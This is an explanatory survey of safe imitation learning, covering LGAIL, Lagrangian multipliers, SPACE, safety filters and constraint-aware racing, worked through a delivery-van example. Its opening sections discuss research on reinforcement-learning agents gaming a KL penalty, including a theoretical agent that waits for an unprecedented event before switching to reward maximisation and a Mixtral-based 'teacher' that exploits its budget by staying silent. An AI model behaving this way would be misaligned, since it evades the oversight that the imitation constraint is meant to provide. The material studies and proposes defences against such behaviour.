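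### When the agent stays close to a copy

These calculations use the expert's true probabilities, but a developer usually has only a trained copy. Suppose the copy is trained on 100 trips by a driver who never takes the river road. A common way to avoid zero probabilities is to add one imaginary trip to each of the three roads before computing the shares, which gives the river road a probability of 1/103. If the city bans the other two roads, conditioning the copy on the ban sends every van along the river. The divergence from the copy is log 103, about 4.6 nats, but it is finite only because of the imaginary trip, and the divergence from the driver is infinite.

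Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that capable agents could exploit such gaps when trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from a copy of a trusted demonstrator. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes this penalty as part of the standard method for training language models on human feedback, but says practices differ when rewards can be checked automatically.

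The theory considers an ideal imitator that weighs all computable explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour and favours those with shorter programs. For each explanation that fits the data, another predicts the same actions until some unprecedented event and reward-maximising actions afterwards. The data cannot rule out this second explanation because the event has not happened yet. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, so the imitator still gives it substantial probability. An agent can then wait for the event and switch to maximising reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays small, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that are unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly.

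Cohen and colleagues tested for this effect by training agents on top of the language model Mixtral. Each agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to give many empty replies, because an empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used most of the budget on the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more. A budget of 10 nats is enough to condition on anything to which Mixtral gives a probability of at least one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. GPT-3.5 chose Mixtral's conversations over the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons, and over the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

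The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily steer a copy of the demonstrator into simple behaviour that the demonstrator would not show. It does not test whether reward-maximising policies are generally simple, because silence was simple for unrelated reasons. The theory's ideal imitator also cannot be built.

One response is to limit the χ² divergence instead of KL. Russo compares the two, and χ² penalises increases in rare actions more heavily. If the expert takes an action once in 10,000 times, a budget of 1 allows its probability to rise to about 16% under KL but only 1% under χ². The χ² limit makes a rare mistake in the copy harder to exploit, but also makes rare but acceptable behaviour harder to reach.

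Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help. With high probability, its estimates never exceed the demonstrator's true probabilities, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator, and it needs a demonstrator who can still answer questions.

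In an online discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that normal behaviour may extrapolate to new situations about as well as reward does, but added that normal behaviour is not necessarily safe. A third disagreed, because people can recognise a good result, such as a won game of chess, even if they would not have made the winning moves. Someone also suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single words to summaries of whole conversations. This might catch the silent teacher, whose individual replies incur little penalty once the pattern is established.

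The second commenter's caveat matters most when the demonstrator breaks the required rule. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator avoids the particular outcomes the developer wants to prevent, but the delivery driver does not avoid the school. A tight KL limit then prevents the van from meeting the rule. At 0.1 nats, the van must still take the school street on about 60% of trips, and it needs 0.38 nats to meet the city's limit. The pessimistic imitator would not help either, because every plausible model of the driver assigns the school street a high probability. If the imitator asked the driver for help, the driver would usually tell it to go past the school.

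## Can the learner practise until it meets a prescribed limit?

A learner that practises in the environment can try behaviour the expert never showed and observe its safety cost. Cheng and colleagues designed Lagrangian generative adversarial imitation learning (LGAIL) for developers who can specify the cost function and allow such practice. LGAIL adds a prescribed cost limit to GAIL and learns a separate policy for each limit from the same expert dataset.

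### GAIL with a price on cost

In LGAIL, the learner still earns GAIL's reward of −log D for resembling the expert, but it also pays for cost. Shao and colleagues, who tested LGAIL against their own algorithms, give its objective, which the policy π minimises and the discriminator D and multiplier λ ≥ 0 maximise:

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] + λ(C(π) − d) − βH(π)

The first two terms measure how well the discriminator can distinguish learner from expert. With the best discriminator, they equal twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant. This divergence is zero if the occupancy measures are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) if they don't overlap at all. The third term penalises cost above the limit d. The fourth term rewards randomness in the policy, with a weight β that the developer chooses.

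Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts with its current policy, and the discriminator trains on the new state-action pairs and the expert's.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, using −log D(s, a) − λc(s, a) as the reward for each step.
3. The multiplier changes to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

In the second step, the learner has to consider later consequences as well as the immediate reward. It usually does this by training two critics, which are neural networks that predict future reward and future cost. *SGPC* (2026) describes the same alternating updates to the policy and multiplier for learners that have an ordinary reward. LGAIL replaces that reward with the discriminator's score.

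The method should produce a safe policy if training reaches a point where no change to the policy lowers the objective and no change to the discriminator or multiplier raises it. If the expected cost were above the limit at that point, a higher multiplier would raise the objective, so the cost must be within the limit. If the multiplier is above zero, the cost can't be below the limit either, because a lower multiplier would then raise the objective. When the limit forces the learner to depart from the expert, its expected cost therefore ends up exactly at the limit, with no safety margin.

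Cheng and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers both convergence and safety. Cheng's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Viable Imitation Learning*, describes the result as a theoretical guarantee that the policy satisfies the prescribed constraint. An earlier version of the work, from 2021, presented LGAIL as a way to learn safe policies from unsafe expert data. The journal article claims more broadly that LGAIL adapts to diverse prescribed constraints. When a constraint is looser than the expert's own cost, the multiplier falls to zero and LGAIL becomes plain GAIL. It can't use the looser limit to do the task better, because its only goal is to resemble the expert.

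According to Shao and colleagues, the LGAIL paper set the limit below the cost of every expert episode. A developer therefore could not have met the limit by reweighting whole episodes.

### The delivery van learns by practising

In the delivery example, the learner makes one choice per trip. If it takes a road with probability q and the driver takes it with probability p, the ideal discriminator gives D = q/(q + p), and the learner's score is log(1 + p/q). An exact copy of the driver scores log 2 on both roads it uses, so it gains nothing by changing.

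With a limit of 0.4 on the average number of school-street trips, the learner settles on 40% school street and 60% ring road:

| | School street | Ring road | River road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of trips | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Learner's share of trips | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Score for resembling the driver | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Penalty, with λ = 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Net reward | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

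The learner now takes the school street less often than the driver did, so the street's score has risen, but the penalty cancels the advantage. The river road carries no penalty, but it would earn nothing for resembling the driver's choices, so the learner has no incentive to try it. LGAIL ends up with the same mixture of routes that reweighting the recorded trips gave, although it had to practise to find it.

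Suppose the learner starts as a copy of the driver, with a multiplier of zero and a step size of 1, and finds the best policy for the current multiplier in each round. The school street's share then falls from 80% to 62%, 50%, 45% and 42%, and keeps approaching 40%. The learner breaks the limit in each of these rounds.

More generally, the multiplier rises only when the cost is above the limit, and each rise equals the step size η times the excess. To raise the multiplier from its starting value λ₀ to its final value λ*, the learner must accumulate a total excess cost of at least (λ* − λ₀)/η. For the van, this is 0.81. If each round has 1,000 trips, the learner makes about 810 more trips past the school than the limit allows before it settles. The guarantee covers the trained policy but not these trips.

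Doubling the step size halves the minimum excess, but large steps make training unstable. With a step size of 5, the school street's share jumps from 80% to 10%, then to 57%, 21% and 63%, and never settles. The developer could instead start with a high multiplier and let it fall. At a multiplier of 2, the van takes the school street on only 10% of trips, and with small steps it can then approach the limit from the safe side. But the developer has to know in advance what counts as high. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the software library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting value or step size may lead to low reward, and a small one to violations.

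Violations during practice matter little in a simulator, where they harm nobody. But the simulator must reproduce the dynamics and the cost well enough for the policy to remain safe outside it.

### How close do trained learners get to the limit?

Cheng and colleagues tested LGAIL in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and concluded that it was effective. Shao and colleagues independently tested it on six Safety Gym tasks and six simulated movement tasks, such as walking and swimming, in which excessive force or speed counts as unsafe. Each unsafe time step adds 1 to the cost. The experts were programs trained by constrained reinforcement learning, and the learners had ten recorded trajectories for each task.

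Shao and colleagues' own three algorithms take the expert's average cost as the limit:

- CCIL uses the same steps as LGAIL, with the expert's average cost in place of the prescribed limit.
- MALM splits each batch of experience 70:30 into training and validation data. It updates the multiplier on the training data as CCIL does, then adjusts it again on the validation data.
- CVAG has no multiplier. If the learner's average cost is within the limit, it takes a step towards greater resemblance to the expert, and otherwise it takes a step that reduces cost.

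CCIL and CVAG would work with a prescribed limit if the developer replaced the expert's average with that limit. MALM is harder to adapt. Its second adjustment minimises the average of (A − λc)², where c is an action's cost and A is its advantage, or how much more imitation reward it brings than the policy's average action. If c is 1 for unsafe steps and 0 for others, the best λ for this formula is the average advantage of the unsafe steps. The cost limit does not appear in the formula, so tightening it would directly change only the first adjustment.

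The comparison also included GAIL, behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, which learns a single function that represents both reward and policy. The table gives each method's results after training. Return is the true task reward, which the learners had no access to, and the average return weights all 12 tasks equally.

| Method | Tasks with cost above the expert's average | Largest excess cost per episode | Average share of the expert's return |
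|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7 of 12 | 393 | 57% |
| GAIL | 12 of 12 | 392 | 83% |
| IQ-Learn | 3 of 12 | 417 | 9% |
| LGAIL | 8 of 12 | 13 | 70% |
| CCIL | 7 of 12 | 11 | 73% |
| MALM | 6 of 12 | 13 | 75% |
| CVAG | 5 of 12 | 5 | 65% |

GAIL exceeded the expert's cost in every task, even though the experts had learned under a cost constraint. Because the comparison is with the expert's average cost, the excess is entirely imitation error. IQ-Learn stayed within the expert's cost in nine tasks but achieved almost nothing in most of them. A robot that achieves nothing can still be safe, so we can conclude little from a low violation count without also knowing the return.

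Penalising cost helped most where GAIL exceeded the expert's average cost by the most. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GAIL's excess was 392 per episode and LGAIL's was only 1. However, LGAIL achieved 52% of the expert's return, compared with 95% for GAIL. On Ant and Humanoid, two walking robots, GAIL's excesses were 242 and 74, and LGAIL had none. The penalty did not help in the task of driving a simple robot to a goal, where LGAIL's excess was 9 and GAIL's was 7.

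Shao and colleagues set LGAIL's limit at 90% of the cost of the lowest-cost expert episode, which is always below the expert's average. In the eight tasks where LGAIL exceeded that average, by 0.2% to 18%, it exceeded its limit by even more. These runs come from a team presenting competing algorithms, used five random seeds per method, and might have improved with better tuning. Still, they show that the theoretical guarantee doesn't ensure that an ordinary training run will meet the limit.

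### Choosing the multiplier

Some of the difficulty comes from the multiplier and also affects learners with a known reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the multiplier's value matters. They trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks, tested 25 fixed multiplier values per task, and repeated the runs with ten random seeds.

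The multiplier that just met a cost limit of 25 per episode was different in each task. It rose with difficulty over the first three tasks, then fell for the hardest. Multipliers above this value lowered the return, so a developer who chooses a high one to be safe loses performance.

Adjusting the multiplier automatically worked as well as the best fixed value in the two easier tasks and better in the two harder ones. But the learner tended to pursue reward first and reduce unsafe behaviour later. After first meeting the limit, it still exceeded it in 21% to 47% of the remaining time steps, depending on the task. Spoor and colleagues conclude that these methods approach a good trade-off over time but should not be considered inherently safe.

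One way to reduce the swings comes from control engineering. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the multiplier as the output of a controller and sets it to

λ = max(0, K_P · v + K_I · I + K_D · r)

where v is the current excess over the limit, I is a running total of the excess that cannot fall below zero, and r is the rise in cost since the last update. The developer chooses the three weights. The ordinary rule uses only the running total. This makes it slow to react: a total built up during a long violation keeps the penalty high after the learner has become safe. The current excess and its rate of change allow an earlier response.

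In Spoor and colleagues' tests, adding the current-excess term made the multiplier steadier but did not reliably reduce violations. The share of time steps above the limit fell from 45% to 17% in one task and from 21% to 2% in another. It rose from 24% to 27% in a third, and in the fourth the learner never met the limit. They tried only one setting of the weights, which gave no weight to the rate of change, so a well-tuned controller could do better. But the new weights replace one sensitive choice with several, which makes tuning itself a problem.

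*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the oscillations to sensitive settings and to the delay between a violation and the response. Its controller, based on active disturbance rejection control, reduced the number of violations by up to 74% and average cost by up to 67%. These results come from learners with a known reward.

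LGAIL's reward changes as it trains, which makes the penalty harder to set. As the van moves away from the driver's habits, the score for a school-street trip rises from 0.69 to 1.10, and the penalty has to grow with it. The right multiplier also depends on the limit. For the van, it is 0.44 for a limit of 0.6, 0.81 for 0.4 and 2.0 for 0.1, so a developer can't reuse one limit's multiplier for another.

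Spoor and colleagues suggest that developers could accept violations during training and deploy the best saved version of the policy. The developer then has to test the chosen version again, because an unsafe version can pass the first test by luck. For example, a van that takes the school street on 45% of trips on average has an 18% chance of taking it on at most 40 of 100 test trips. If a developer tests ten equally unsafe versions, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes.

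### When the expert offers no guidance

Practice lets LGAIL meet limits that cannot be met by reweighting the expert's behaviour. But once the learner goes beyond the behaviour the expert demonstrates, imitation may give it no information about which safe behaviour still completes the task.

The reason is the formula for the ideal discriminator, D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. If the expert never visits a state-action pair, ρ_E is zero there, so D is 1 and the score −log D is 0, however often the learner visits it. The objective therefore depends on how much time the learner spends outside the expert's support, but not on what it does there.

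Suppose the city bans both the school street and the ring road, so the van can either take the river road or wait at the depot. Neither option has a cost and the driver never chose either, so both score zero, although only the river road gets the parcels to the shop. If the objective includes a reward for randomness, the learner will choose each option half the time. If there were nine more useless options, it would deliver on one trip in eleven.

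A longer task can break the tie if unfamiliar behaviour leads back to something the expert did. If the recordings also show the driver unloading at the shop, the learner can earn a score for unloading, but only if it reaches the shop. The river road then scores higher than waiting at the depot. The learner still cannot tell from the recordings whether the river road is better than a cycle path that reaches the shop just as quickly, unless the two routes differ in later states or in the stated cost.

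LGAIL may also leave the expert's support when it doesn't have to. Suppose a trip costs 1 by the school street, 0.25 by the ring road and 0 by the river road, and the average must not exceed 0.3. The driver uses only the first two roads, which are enough to meet the limit. Reweighting the driver's trips gives about 7% school street and 93% ring road, while LGAIL settles on about 20% school street, 40% ring road and 40% river road. Reweighting can't add river road trips, but LGAIL can because the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite outside the expert's support. Here, adding some river road trips increases the divergence less than relying almost entirely on the ring road. If the river road floods every winter, neither the discriminator nor the stated cost will reflect it.

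A real discriminator is a neural network trained on limited data, and it will usually give different scores to different unfamiliar actions. Actions score higher when they more closely resemble the recordings in the features the network uses. An alley beside the school street might score well because its coordinates are similar, even if it is too narrow for a van. The network can break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the action that completes the task.

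### Starting from an unsafe policy with a known reward

A known reward solves this problem because it also scores behaviour that the expert never tried. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the developer has a reward function, a cost function, a limit and a baseline policy, which can come from human demonstrations and may violate the limit. The learner uses the baseline as a guide during training but can depart from it.

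The SPACE algorithm updates the policy in three steps. It first increases expected reward, keeping the new policy close to the current one. It then makes the smallest change that brings the policy within a set distance of the baseline. Finally, it makes the smallest change that brings the estimated cost within the limit. Because this step comes last, it can correct any increase in cost caused by moving towards an unsafe baseline.

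The allowed distance from the baseline starts small, and there might be no safe policy within it. In the delivery van example, every policy whose total variation distance from the driver's is less than 0.4 is unsafe. SPACE therefore increases the allowed distance whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous round, by an amount proportional to the square of the difference between the current cost and the limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase ensures that the region around the baseline overlaps the set of safe policies. In the simulated circle task, where a robot earns reward for following a wide circle but must stay in a narrower safe area, adjusting the distance produced 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

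The SPACE experiments covered two robot tasks, two traffic management tasks and a car-racing game. In the racing game, the baseline policy came from a person's recorded driving, and the constraint allowed at most five uses of the brakes. The baseline policy earned a reward of only about 5 but was still useful. The learner moved closer to it early in training and further away later, when the learner could do better on its own. SPACE earned at least 10% more reward in this game than the best competing method.

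Across the five tasks, SPACE had 10 times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward on average than leading safe reinforcement learning algorithms. It was the only method tested that met the constraints in every task. The competing methods that also used the baseline added an imitation term to the reward, with a weight that was either fixed or decreased over time. Those with a fixed weight stayed too close to the poor human policy, while those with a decreasing weight made less use of that policy from the start.

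SPACE also worked with baselines that were unsafe by design. In the robot tasks, the learner met the limit with both an unsafe baseline that had high reward and a very safe baseline that had low reward. The unsafe baseline helped the learner improve faster at first, while the safe one helped more later.

The safety step is meant to keep every round's policy within the limit, but it relies on linear approximations of how cost changes with the network's parameters, so some violations remain even after a tenfold reduction. The convergence proof covers a simplified problem in which the safe set and the region around the baseline are both convex. It guarantees only that the algorithm finds a point where small changes bring almost no improvement. Yang and colleagues also note that the region may not grow enough to contain the best policy.

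In the delivery example, if the city bans the school street and the ring road, a reward of 5 for the river road and 0 for waiting at the depot is enough to determine what the van should do. Without a reward, SPACE has no first step. A developer could substitute the discriminator's score, but then the first two steps would both move the policy towards the driver's behaviour, and the river road and the depot would be tied again. The developer therefore has to write a reward by hand or infer one from the trip records, and an inferred reward has to be accurate for a road that the driver never used.

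## Can a safety layer correct an imitator that was trained without the constraint?

LGAIL and SPACE build the constraint into training, so each new limit requires more training. A safety layer, usually called a safety filter in robotics papers, leaves the trained policy unchanged and replaces its unsafe actions before the machine carries them out. The developer must state the constraint as a rule that applies at every step and predict what each action will lead to. A 40% limit on school-street trips would not work, because no single trip breaks it.

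### Choosing a replacement

Most layers pick the safe action nearest to the proposed one. If the policy proposes a in state s, and S(s) is the set of safe actions there, the machine carries out the a′ in S(s) that minimises

‖a′ − a‖²

A safe proposal is its own nearest safe action, so the layer lets it through unchanged.

The hard part is working out which actions belong in S(s). An action is safe only if the agent can still stay safe after taking it, so checking for immediate violations isn't enough. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road 30 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but every action now ends in a collision. It needed to start braking at least half a second earlier.

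Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, define this precisely. Let d(s) be a safety cost that is zero or negative in acceptable states. The danger of an action is

w(s, a) = min over the agent's later policies, max over what others might do, max over later times, of d

The action is safe if w(s, a) ≤ 0, meaning at least one continuation avoids every violation even if other road users behave as badly as the model allows.

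Many robot safety layers use a quicker test called a control barrier function. The developer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to an obstacle, and the layer enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh. With α = 2 per second, a gripper 10 cm from an obstacle may approach it at up to 20 cm/s. At 1 cm the limit falls to 2 cm/s, and because it keeps shrinking with distance, the gripper never reaches the obstacle. Distance alone works as h only if the machine can change speed almost instantly. For the car, h must also account for braking distance.

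None of these tests checks whether the replacement completes the task. For instance, if the city bans both of the driver's roads, the nearest safe action may be to stay at the depot.

### Finding safe actions on a highway

Geiger and Straehle built their safety layer for imitating highway drivers, whose actions are forward and sideways accelerations. The layer divides the possible actions into a grid of boxes and tests a few actions in each box by simulating an emergency brake and evasive manoeuvres against the worst-case behaviour of the surrounding cars.

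To classify a whole box as safe, the layer must extend these few results to the actions in between. One version uses a limit L on how fast w can change as the action changes. If a tested action has w = −0.5, every action within a distance of 0.5/L is also safe. The proven value of L can grow exponentially with the number of steps considered. If each step can magnify a difference by a factor of 1.1, L grows about 117-fold over 50 steps, and the distance each test covers shrinks by the same factor. The other version tests only the corners of each box, which is enough if the dynamics are linear and the safety cost is convex.

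When the policy proposes an action in an unsafe box, the layer moves it to the matching position in the nearest safe box. The probability density at a safe action is then a simple sum over all the proposals that end up there, so GAIL can train the policy with the layer in place. Moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe point instead would put many actions on the boundary, and the policy would no longer have the ordinary probability density that GAIL needs.

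The layer also stores the last fallback manoeuvre that passed the test and carries it out if it later finds no safe box. A car that starts with a safe action therefore stays safe as long as the other cars keep within the assumed limits.

### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

It is much cheaper to train an ordinary imitator and add the layer at the end. Geiger and Straehle proved that this can cost a lot of performance. Let ε be the total variation distance between the demonstrator's state-action distribution and that of the trained imitator, T the number of steps, and c_max the largest cost per step by the demonstrator's own standards. If the layer was present in training, the imitator's total cost differs from the demonstrator's by at most

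2εT · c_max

If the developer adds the safety layer after training, then on some tasks the imitator does worse than one trained with the constraint, by at least a constant times min(εT², T) · c_max. For small ε, this gap grows with the square of the task's length, T. Both imitators obey the safety rule, so the gap is entirely in how well they do the task.

In their example, a demonstrator always follows another car at a constant distance. At each step, the imitator has a small probability of speeding up by mistake. When it does, it gets dangerously close, but it has learned to drop back. An added safety layer forbids the dangerous position, so the only safe action left is to swerve onto the side strip. The imitator has never been there and does not know how to return, so it stays there for the rest of the drive.

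With a mistake probability of 0.001 per step, the original imitator is away from the demonstrator's position for about 3 steps in 1,000. With the added layer, it is away for an average of about 5 of the first 100 steps and 368 of the first 1,000. This resembles the compounding error of behaviour cloning, except that the layer's corrections lead the imitator into unfamiliar states. An imitator that trains with the layer in place can learn to return from the side strip, or to avoid the mistake that leads there.

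The theorem assumes a demonstrator who always acts safely. Geiger and Straehle expect an even larger gap if the demonstrator is unsafe. But the linear bound is of little use in that case, because no safe policy can be close to an unsafe demonstrator's. If the city bans the school street, the van's policy must differ from the driver's by at least 0.8, so the bound is at least 2 × 0.8 × T, which is more than the largest possible loss over T steps.

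Training with the safety layer and adding it afterwards gave similar results when Geiger and Straehle tested both on about 1,500 car trajectories that drones had recorded above a highway. Neither approach caused a crash, whereas GAIL without a layer crashed or left the road in 11% to 13% of runs. With the more flexible of two policy types, the average distance from the real driver's position was 0.57 or 0.58 for the two versions trained with the layer, 0.59 when they added it afterwards, and 0.44 for GAIL without a layer. They measured these distances over only four seconds, which may be too short to reveal a loss that grows quadratically with time.

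Later work on learners with a known reward also supports training with the layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Both rely on practice and a reward, which an expert dataset does not provide.

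### Safe robots that do not finish the task

Recent tests on real robots show how much an added safety layer can hurt performance. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each model learned from demonstrations of two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. The researchers then placed an obstacle on the direct path. The ordinary demonstrations had included obstacles, but none that blocked this path.

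Every run without a layer ended in a collision, and no run with the layer did. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task, whether or not it collided:

| Model and task | No layer | Layer | Layer, varied demonstrations | Layer, demonstrated detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
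| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With ordinary demonstrations, the layer made π0.5 safe but nearly useless. With the layer on, π0.5 did better after training on the demonstrations in the last two columns. In the varied demonstrations, the robot reached the goal by curved or sideways paths with no obstacle in the way, and in the detours it went round or over one. Every column used the same total number of demonstrations, which suggests that the improvement came from familiarity with the states into which the layer pushes the robot. Even after this training, π0.5 without the layer collided in 20% to 35% of sponge runs, and in 50% to 65% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

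A safety layer can also keep the robot on its intended path and only slow or stop it, as in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025). Before each short movement, the layer checks that the robot could still stop in time if a nearby person moved as fast as the model of human motion allows. The policy's inputs are joint positions and images but not speeds, so a pause doesn't make them unusual.

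They tested the braking layer on sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a printed mouth. Average task success was 79% without the layer and 80% with it, while the share of time spent violating the constraint fell from 56% to zero. On the sorting task, a barrier-function layer that pushed the robot away from the person succeeded in only 43% of runs, compared with 80% for braking. In three simulated tasks, the barrier-function layer averaged 4% success and braking about 70%.

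Braking works because people move out of the way. Huang and colleagues' obstacles don't move, so a robot that only brakes would wait in front of them forever. A van permanently banned from the school street would also wait forever if its policy kept choosing that street and it could only brake.

### When the layer's model is wrong

A safety layer does not always reduce task success. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier-function layer to π0.5 and tested it on SafeLIBERO, their set of 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. Obstacle avoidance improved by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. Collisions do not end an episode here, so the layer probably increased task success by keeping the robot from knocking things over.

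The safety layer's guarantee is narrow. A vision-language model identifies the single most dangerous object, a detector locates it, and the layer encloses the object and the robot's hand in ellipsoids. If all three steps are accurate, the hand cannot hit that object, but the guarantee does not cover the rest of the arm.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. Its safety layer checks points spread over the surface of both and adds a margin large enough to cover the gaps between the points. On SafeLIBERO, the layer raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, with more task success than π0.5 alone. Collisions remain possible because the guarantee holds only if the sensors never underestimate the size of an obstacle, and they occurred in the other 8.8% of episodes.

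Errors in the safety layer's model of the dynamics can be just as harmful. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) flew a small quadrotor between obstacles with a behaviour-cloning policy and a safety layer. The quadrotor crashed in 40% of flights through one of the two obstacle layouts. The layer's model assumed that the quadrotor could tilt instantly, and in a simulation where this was true, the same layer prevented the crash.

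Another test used a simulated aircraft that had to stay on a runway using only a camera. A safety layer with access to the aircraft's true position kept it on the runway, but the policy underneath could not steer it back to the centreline. A layer that had to estimate the position from images was only slightly safer than no layer, even after training on 10,000 extra labelled images.

### Training the policy to need fewer corrections

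SAFE-GIL, Ciftci and colleagues' own method, prepares the policy for dangerous states during data collection. At each step, a program calculates the disturbance that would push the machine most directly towards a violation and adds a random amount of it to the expert's action. The dataset stores the action the expert intended, so it shows how to recover from the disturbed states. Ordinary behaviour cloning then trains the policy on these examples.

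Behaviour cloning crashed the quadrotor in 11 of 20 flights over four layouts, two of which were new to it. SAFE-GIL had no crashes, although with only 20 flights, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%. In a simulated driving task, random disturbances did not make the policy safer, so the direction of the disturbance matters. Raising the maximum size of SAFE-GIL's disturbances from 20% to 60% of the steering range cut collisions from 19% to 7% but made safe trips less efficient, raising their average cost by 6%.

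The developer must know the constraint before recording starts, and the expert must respect it. If a disturbance pushed the delivery driver towards the school street, the driver would carry on past the school.

In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) allowed for experts who sometimes fail. They trained one network to predict the car's next state and another to estimate whether that state is safe, then penalised the policy for actions that probably lead to unsafe states. They took the safety labels from practice laps, counting every state on a successful lap as safe and every state on a failed lap as unsafe unless safe states surrounded it.

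A simulated car trained with the penalty completed 50 laps in a row using only a camera and speed measurements, while one trained the same way without the penalty never completed more than ten. The car trained with the penalty was 18% slower than the expert. Its training was stopped when performance peaked, because performance tended to get worse afterwards.

Cao and Borrelli's 2026 method of alternating imitation and safety steps does without a penalty, because a penalty always settles for a compromise. Suppose the expert drives at 50 km/h and the new limit is 30. If the loss is the squared difference from the expert's speed plus λ times the squared excess over the limit, the best speed is

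(50 + 30λ) / (1 + λ)

This speed is 31.8 km/h for λ = 10 and 30.2 km/h for λ = 100, and it stays above 30 km/h however large λ is. Alternating imitation and safety steps can bring the speed to within 0.01 km/h of the limit. This takes eight safety steps per round if each imitation step covers a tenth of the distance to 50 km/h and each safety step, which moves towards the nearest safe action, halves the excess over the limit.

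Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the policy's actions approach the safe set in every training state as the number of safety steps grows. The expert's actions may be unsafe, but the safe actions in each training state must form a nonempty convex set. Each safety step must move the network's outputs mostly towards the safe set. Training must also recalculate the nearest safe actions at every step, unless the network can exactly reproduce those already calculated.

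In a small control problem where most training states needed correction, the method cut episodes with violations from 58% to at most 1%. The racing test was harder, partly because the expert itself often left the track:

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a safety layer | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Imitator of the expert | 15% | 5.144 s |
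| Imitator of the expert with a safety layer | 7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, best weight | 6% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 1% | 5.139 s |

The result in the last row depends on a large enough safety weight, which sets the size of the safety steps. At weights of 1 or below, the alternating method had violations in 13% of episodes, more than the penalty method at its best. Above 1, the alternating method worked consistently, whereas the penalty method became slower and less safe at large weights.

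However, Cao and Borrelli found that their proof does not explain this success. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps needed correction. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, 88% to 95% of the change from each block of safety steps fell on states that were already safe, which breaks the condition that steps move mostly towards the safe set.

The improvement came from the data instead. Training used DAgger, and the safety steps changed which states the learner asked the expert about. The expert's answers in those states were safer to imitate. Cao and Borrelli then trained imitators from scratch on the final datasets, without any safety steps. Imitators trained on the dataset from an alternating run had violations in 4% of episodes, compared with 31% for those trained on the dataset from an ordinary run.

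Cao and Borrelli could query their expert, a control program, throughout training, which is not possible with a fixed dataset. Where few states need correction, the proof does not show that safety steps alone would help. Even with such an expert, Cao and Borrelli consider a safety layer a sensible fallback, because their guarantee covers only the states in the training data.

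## What can recorded data do if it is more varied than one expert's?

Because LGAIL trains by interacting with the environment, it can find behaviour the expert never showed. A developer who has only recordings needs them to contain that behaviour already, and one expert's dataset often does not. Some datasets cover many ways of doing a task, good and bad, and label every step with its reward and cost. Others have no such labels but include examples of behaviour the developer considers unacceptable.

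In the delivery example, a labelled dataset might record the value and cost of each trip made by the whole fleet, including drivers who use the river road. The single driver's records contain no river road trips and no values.

### Copying only the trajectories within the limit

BC-Safe, the simplest way to use labelled data, discards every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit and applies behaviour cloning to the rest. This is the conditioning on acceptable trajectories described earlier, but with many demonstrators instead of one.

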